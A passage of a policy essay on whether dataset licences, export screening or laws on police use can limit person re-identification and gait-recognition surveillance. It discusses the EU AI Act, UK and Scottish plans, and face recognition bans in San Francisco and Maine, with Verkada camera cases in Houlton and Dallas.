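Checking a buyer's name against the list can miss a listed organisation. Beihang's main entry is under Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, with "Beihang University" as an alias, so a clerk who searched only the main names for "Beihang" would have missed it. The 2019 decision listed SenseTime as "Sense Time", and the bureau added the name without the space nearly eight months later. NUDT had used four other names since it was listed, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn, and the bureau added those only in June 2019.

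Screening by name also flags the wrong parties. In December 2013 the bureau listed SATCO GmbH, of Bremen, Germany, as part of a ring that bought American goods in breach of sanctions. An unrelated company with the same name complained that the listing was hurting it. The bureau then found that no company called SATCO GmbH legally existed in Bremen, and removed the entry in February 2015.

A researcher's employer may be just as hard to establish. The Gait3D paper's lead author was an intern at JD.com, and someone in that position could honestly apply for a dataset as either a student or a company employee.

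A university office that doesn't recognize an applicant's laboratory and finds no match on any list might decide by the applicant's country. Harvey counted more than 90 research projects in China that used the Duke footage in 2018. Ten of his 13 entries are from that year. Refusing every Chinese applicant would have blocked those ten and about 80 others. Some of the others may have had security ties that Harvey didn't record, but most probably came from ordinary university groups. That policy would have let through every British and American user on his list, including the companies and the agencies with police or intelligence work.

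That is a bad trade even for someone who cares only about surveillance in China, because the refused groups could have used Market-1501 instead. The harm to the researchers would be more certain than the benefit. Someone refused because of where they work or, worse, their nationality can't prove that they won't help the police, and will reasonably conclude that the check had nothing to do with the police.

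The time screening takes is a smaller problem. Peng and colleagues' sample suggests that papers from 2020 used the Duke data and its derivatives about 365 times. At an hour for each check, one person could have checked them all in about nine working weeks. But this assumes that everyone would have applied to the same office, and the popular derivatives were on other people's websites. Users of open code are even harder to screen, because nobody sells the code, copies are as good as the original, and its author may not know that a user exists.

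### Suppliers and their own governments

Export checks apply only when something crosses a border, and most of the documented police use did not involve an export. Track, Flock and Fusus are American products that American police use. Osaka University worked with the Japanese police, Wintics with the French police and, by its own account, Watrix with the Chinese police. The 2024 proposal was about foreign-security end users, so it would not have covered a police department in Tennessee.

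A company could still adopt a policy of not selling to its own government's police. Veritone and Axon have no reason to, because they want police as customers. A general supplier such as Amazon would have to decide that a lawful public body was an unacceptable customer.

BriefCam did export its software from Israel to the French police. But the United States has no arms embargo on France, and few governments would consider the French police a dangerous customer. An exporter who ran every check described here would have approved the sale. The French data protection authority intervened only after the press had reported on the software.

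## Can the law stop it at the point of use?

A law on how police may use software can cover tools that licences and export checks miss, including those a police force buys at home or builds itself. Most current laws focus on face recognition. EU law also covers gait recognition, but it is unsettled whether it covers searches by clothing and build. American bans on face recognition do not cover those searches.

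### The case for regulating use

Suppose a physiotherapy clinic and a police force download the same pose estimation program. Withdrawing it would hurt the clinic's patients, while the police could switch to another program. A rule that officers may not identify people by their walk without a court's permission would not affect the clinic, and it would apply to the police whether they downloaded the software, bought it or wrote it.

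Police are easier to check than the unknown users of a free program, because they have budgets and may have to explain in court how they found a suspect. Many commercial systems also log their users' actions. Houlton, a small town in Maine, bought 50 cameras from the security company Verkada and said they were to protect town property. Bangor Daily News (2025) obtained the access logs. More than 56,000 entries showed officials turning on a live feed, and others apparently recorded searches for specific people and vehicles.

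Still, somebody has to ask for the logs, and French regulators looked into police use of BriefCam only after a press report.

JUSTICE (2026), a British law reform charity, wants a law based on "purpose and function". It would cover any tool that identifies, matches, monitors or profiles people for law enforcement, whichever part of the body or clothing the tool uses. Most existing laws start from a list of technologies or a definition of biometric data, so what they cover depends heavily on what the list or definition includes.

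### Live and recorded searches under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has special rules for remote biometric identification. This means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The rules for police depend on whether the search is live.

| | Live, in places open to the public | On recordings |
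|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Banned, with exceptions | Allowed, but high-risk |
| Permitted purposes | Finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; finding suspects in listed serious crimes | Targeted searches linked to an offence, a threat of one, or a missing person |
| Approval | A court or independent authority, beforehand; in an emergency, police must apply within 24 hours | Beforehand or within 48 hours, except for a first identification of a suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence |
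| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

The exceptions for live searches apply only in countries that have passed a law to allow them.

The duties for searching recordings were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification. Until then, police who search recordings must follow data protection law and their country's criminal procedure, but not the Act's approval rule.

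Gait recognition falls within the Act, whose introductory text lists gait, posture and body shape among the human features that software can use for biometric identification. The Act's rules on biometric identification therefore apply to a police force that compares a person's walk on camera with stored records of how known people walk, but not to a clinic that measures a patient's stride without trying to identify the patient.

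It is less clear whether the Act applies to re-ID. The software usually relies on both body shape, which is a human feature, and clothing, which isn't. The Act also refers to establishing someone's identity, whereas re-ID may only establish that the woman at the shoe display is the same "number 17" who came through the entrance. The case for applying the Act is stronger when police use a photograph of a named suspect to search a city's recordings, because every match then adds to what they know about somebody they have identified.

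### Is a green coat biometric data?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that re-ID is unlikely to count as biometric identification under the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police. If it did count, police would have to show that a search was strictly necessary, a harder test than the one for ordinary personal data.

Under the directive, biometric data must:

- result from "specific technical processing";
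- relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics;
- allow or confirm that person's unique identification.

Nguyen and colleagues accept that re-ID processes data much as biometric software does, since it turns a suspect's photograph into a template and compares that with the people in the recordings. But they think it fails the other two tests because it relies on soft biometrics and on clothes and bags, which are not stable, distinctive or unique, and often on pictures too poor to show anything more. They also warn that if a combination of such traits were enough, any AI search for a person's appearance would be biometric identification, and the line between biometric and personal data would blur.

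They rely partly on a 2012 opinion from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection regulators, that a soft trait is not biometric data because it doesn't identify anyone uniquely. This is true of a green coat or a heavy build on its own, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves open what happens when software combines hundreds of such cues.

They also cite 2020 guidance on video from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party. The board holds that a system may sort people by age and gender without falling under the rules for sensitive data, provided it doesn't create templates to identify individuals. This gives their argument little support, because re-ID creates a template for each person in order to find that person again.

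The same guidance includes an example much closer to re-ID. If a shop stores templates of visitors' physical characteristics to detect when someone comes back or moves to another part of the building, the EDPB treats this as biometric identification, even if the shop doesn't know the visitor's name. The system that followed number 17 fits that description, at least if it relied on her build.

So Nguyen and colleagues' argument is stronger for software that matches only clothes than for software that uses the body. Police would struggle to prove which kind they have, because it is often unclear what a match was based on. A regulator could reasonably ask them to show that their software ignores the body before treating its use as a clothing search.

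A good reason to treat clothes differently from faces is that people can change their jacket after a database leak, but not their face. However, changing clothes protects only people who know that police are following them, and it can't protect anyone from a search of last month's recordings.

Data protection law applies to re-ID even if it isn't biometric. The Article 29 Working Party considered that a whole video surveillance system processes data about identifiable people, even if nobody ever identifies some of those it films. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2024 EDPB opinion on AI models that produce personal data even though they weren't designed to. A police force therefore can't avoid the rules by using a model trained only on objects.

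The directive's rule on profiling offers less protection. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that seriously affect someone, and a search result is normally a lead that officers then check. Yet the search can reveal a lot before anyone makes a decision. Nguyen and colleagues point out that repeated matches outside religious or political buildings may disclose sensitive information.

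### Clothing search in the British plans

The British government put the same question to the public. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) sorted police tools into three groups:

- *biometric* tools match faces, fingerprints or DNA, and could also use voices or walks;
- *inferential* tools interpret movement, such as someone pacing at a known suicide spot;
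- *object recognition* tools match bags, hats and vehicles.

One example of object recognition was searching hundreds of hours of high-street recordings to trace the route of a wanted person wearing a particular jacket. The consultation asked whether the new law should cover such tools.

The jacket example is effectively a person search, since police want to know where the wearer went. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, searching with pictures of bags alone scored 18.5 mAP on the CUHK03 re-ID benchmark, far below the 33.8 for whole people but enough to show that a bag can lead to its owner. The division into three groups also fails for software that matches build and clothing together, which belongs in two of them.

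Existing law is hard to follow even on face recognition. The Home Office gives the example of someone in Croydon, south London, who wants to understand the legal basis for live face recognition on their high street. They would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, national police guidance and detailed local documents.

The government announced its plans in November 2026 in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A new watchdog would oversee police use of current and future technologies and could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. Police and private businesses would each get a legal code. The formal response to the consultation, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), extends the framework to other public bodies, although the consultation had proposed limiting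 it to law enforcement.

William Webster, the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but listed several gaps. These include who will judge whether a particular use is acceptable, what "necessity" and "proportionality" will mean, and how the rules will be enforced on businesses. He considers it essential that Parliament can add technologies later. That would help with future tools, but clothing search already exists, and the government can decide on it now. When Webster wrote on 17 November, the government had not yet put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

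### Scotland's strategy from 2011

Scottish politicians have argued mostly about live face recognition. Police Scotland doesn't have it, according to *Biometrics commissioner urges primary legislation on facial recognition in policing* (Gilmour, 2026). In *From ambivalence to assurance*, Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, draws attention to software such as BriefCam, which joint council and police camera systems already use. The national strategy for public cameras dates from 2011, before such tools were common.

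Scotland also has no surveillance camera commissioner or code of practice, unlike England and Wales. According to Plastow, this leaves data protection law, enforced by the UK's Information Commissioner, as the only outside control. He wants a new strategy for all public surveillance and a modern code for cameras. He also asked the justice secretary to consider primary legislation on live face recognition. He repeated that call at the end of September (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation*).

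Plastow thinks Police Scotland should have live face recognition, and he objects that shops already use it against shoplifters while politicians hesitate to give it to the police. He wants new rules so that officers can act with confidence. This makes his complaint about the 2011 strategy more persuasive, because he has no motive to exaggerate the dangers of video analytics.

The Scottish government is considering whether to extend the Scottish commissioner's remit to public-space cameras. Biometric Update's *UK biometrics watchdog backs expanded oversight role for Scotland* reports that Webster's office supports a stronger role for him and has warned that his limited powers and resources may "restrict effective oversight". Without the extension, BriefCam searches by clothing or direction of travel could continue with no specialist regulator, even if Scotland passed a strict facial recognition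 law.

### American bans that name the face

San Francisco's 2019 ordinance made it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology, which it defines as an automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify or verify someone "based on an individual's face". A program that finds the same person by coat, build and backpack falls outside that definition. Veritone designed one such program, Track, for police who could not search by face.

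Maine's 2021 statewide law bars towns and their employees from obtaining, possessing or using a facial surveillance system, or information derived from one, according to The County's *Houlton's surveillance cameras are gone, but where is the data?* (2026). The ACLU of Maine describes narrow exceptions that let police with probable cause in a serious crime ask the FBI or the state's vehicle licensing office to run a search. The result alone doesn't justify an arrest. People who think an official has broken the law can sue.

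In Houlton, three residents spent two years trying to find out what the town's Verkada cameras did. The police chief acknowledged in court that they could filter people by clothing and by face, according to The County's *Houlton officials knew of facial recognition on disabled cameras*. The council then adopted a policy of keeping face recognition off, The County's *Houlton will turn its controversial surveillance cameras back on* reports. The dispute continued, and the town removed the cameras in February 2026 under a settlement.

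The residents' complaint worked because the cameras had a facial recognition function, and the law forbids even possessing one. If Verkada had sold Houlton the same cameras with only the clothing search, the residents would have had no claim under that law, and the town could have kept searching the footage for people by their clothing.

### Dallas and a promise to leave a function off

Dallas, Texas, is buying from the same company but has no law like Maine's. In February 2026 its council approved a $4.6 million agreement to replace police cameras with Verkada equipment, as the Dallas Observer's *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won't use facial recognition* reported in August. About 431 of the cameras, which can recognise faces and detect crowds, were active by then. Sergeant Adam Reinhart said that the department did not use face recognition and did not plan to. He said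 that switching it on would need a committee hearing and a full council vote, and that an audit would show the change.

Those safeguards depend on the council and the police keeping to them. Nick Hudson of the ACLU of Texas argued that without a "binding public commitment" residents have no guarantee that the face function will stay off. Houlton had gone further than Dallas by adopting a written policy, but the cameras there still contained the face function.

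Reinhart's statement also needs qualifying, because Dallas police had announced a separate face search program two years earlier. Axios' *Dallas Police Department to try facial recognition software* (2024) describes a plan to search images from recordings or photographs, but not livestreams, with a supervisor's approval. The Dallas Observer's *Dallas Police Ramping Up Use of Facial Recognition Tech for Case Solving* later reported that 94 approved requests had produced leads in 34 cases. Unless the department has since dropped that program, its promise covers the cameras but not its investigations, so officers could still take a face from a Verkada recording and search for it elsewhere.

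Officers in Dallas can already search the Verkada recordings by clothing, gender, appearance, and items such as a backpack or hat. The department used the cameras to monitor crowds at hotels as World Cup teams came and went. Reinhart described a match to a blue truck as a lead, not probable cause. That description fits an investigator working on one case, but it doesn't limit how many people the department can search for, or why. The promise about faces doesn't restrict any of these uses.

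Austin, another Texas city, has considered a broader approach. A draft put before its council (City of Austin, 2026) defines surveillance technology to include systems that "aggregate or analyze data for the purpose of monitoring persons or locations" in public. That wording would cover a clothing search whether or not it counts as biometric. It might also cover software that only counts crowds, so a city that adopted the wording would need lighter rules for harmless uses. *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) suggests a way to do this, with general rules and safeguards in the main law and detailed rules for specific technologies in secondary legislation.

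### Governments that do not accept limits

The most serious objection to laws on use is that they restrain only governments that accept limits. No European or American rule on use binds the police in Xinjiang. The AI Act doesn't stop a European company from selling a system abroad that police at home may not use, and it exempts systems used only for national security. The British consultation left out covert use, which falls under a separate law from 2000.

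Governments that accept limits can loosen them, as France did when it extended its temporary camera trial to 2030. The EU's rule requiring approval to search recordings had not yet applied when lawmakers postponed it.

Laws on use can't prevent surveillance everywhere, but the alternatives do no better against the governments that such laws fail to restrain. Neither dataset licences nor the US Entity List kept Chinese surveillance companies away from public re-ID data. If outsiders have no way to stop a determined state, the measures should be compared by how well they work in countries where courts and regulators can act. Much of the best-documented police use comes from such countries, including the United States, France and Japan, though this is partly because they leave more public records.

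Laws that restrict use also don't depend only on a government's goodwill. Maine lets residents sue, so officials in Houlton had to answer questions in court about cameras they had wanted to keep. The state legislature could repeal that law, but a town council or a police department can't.
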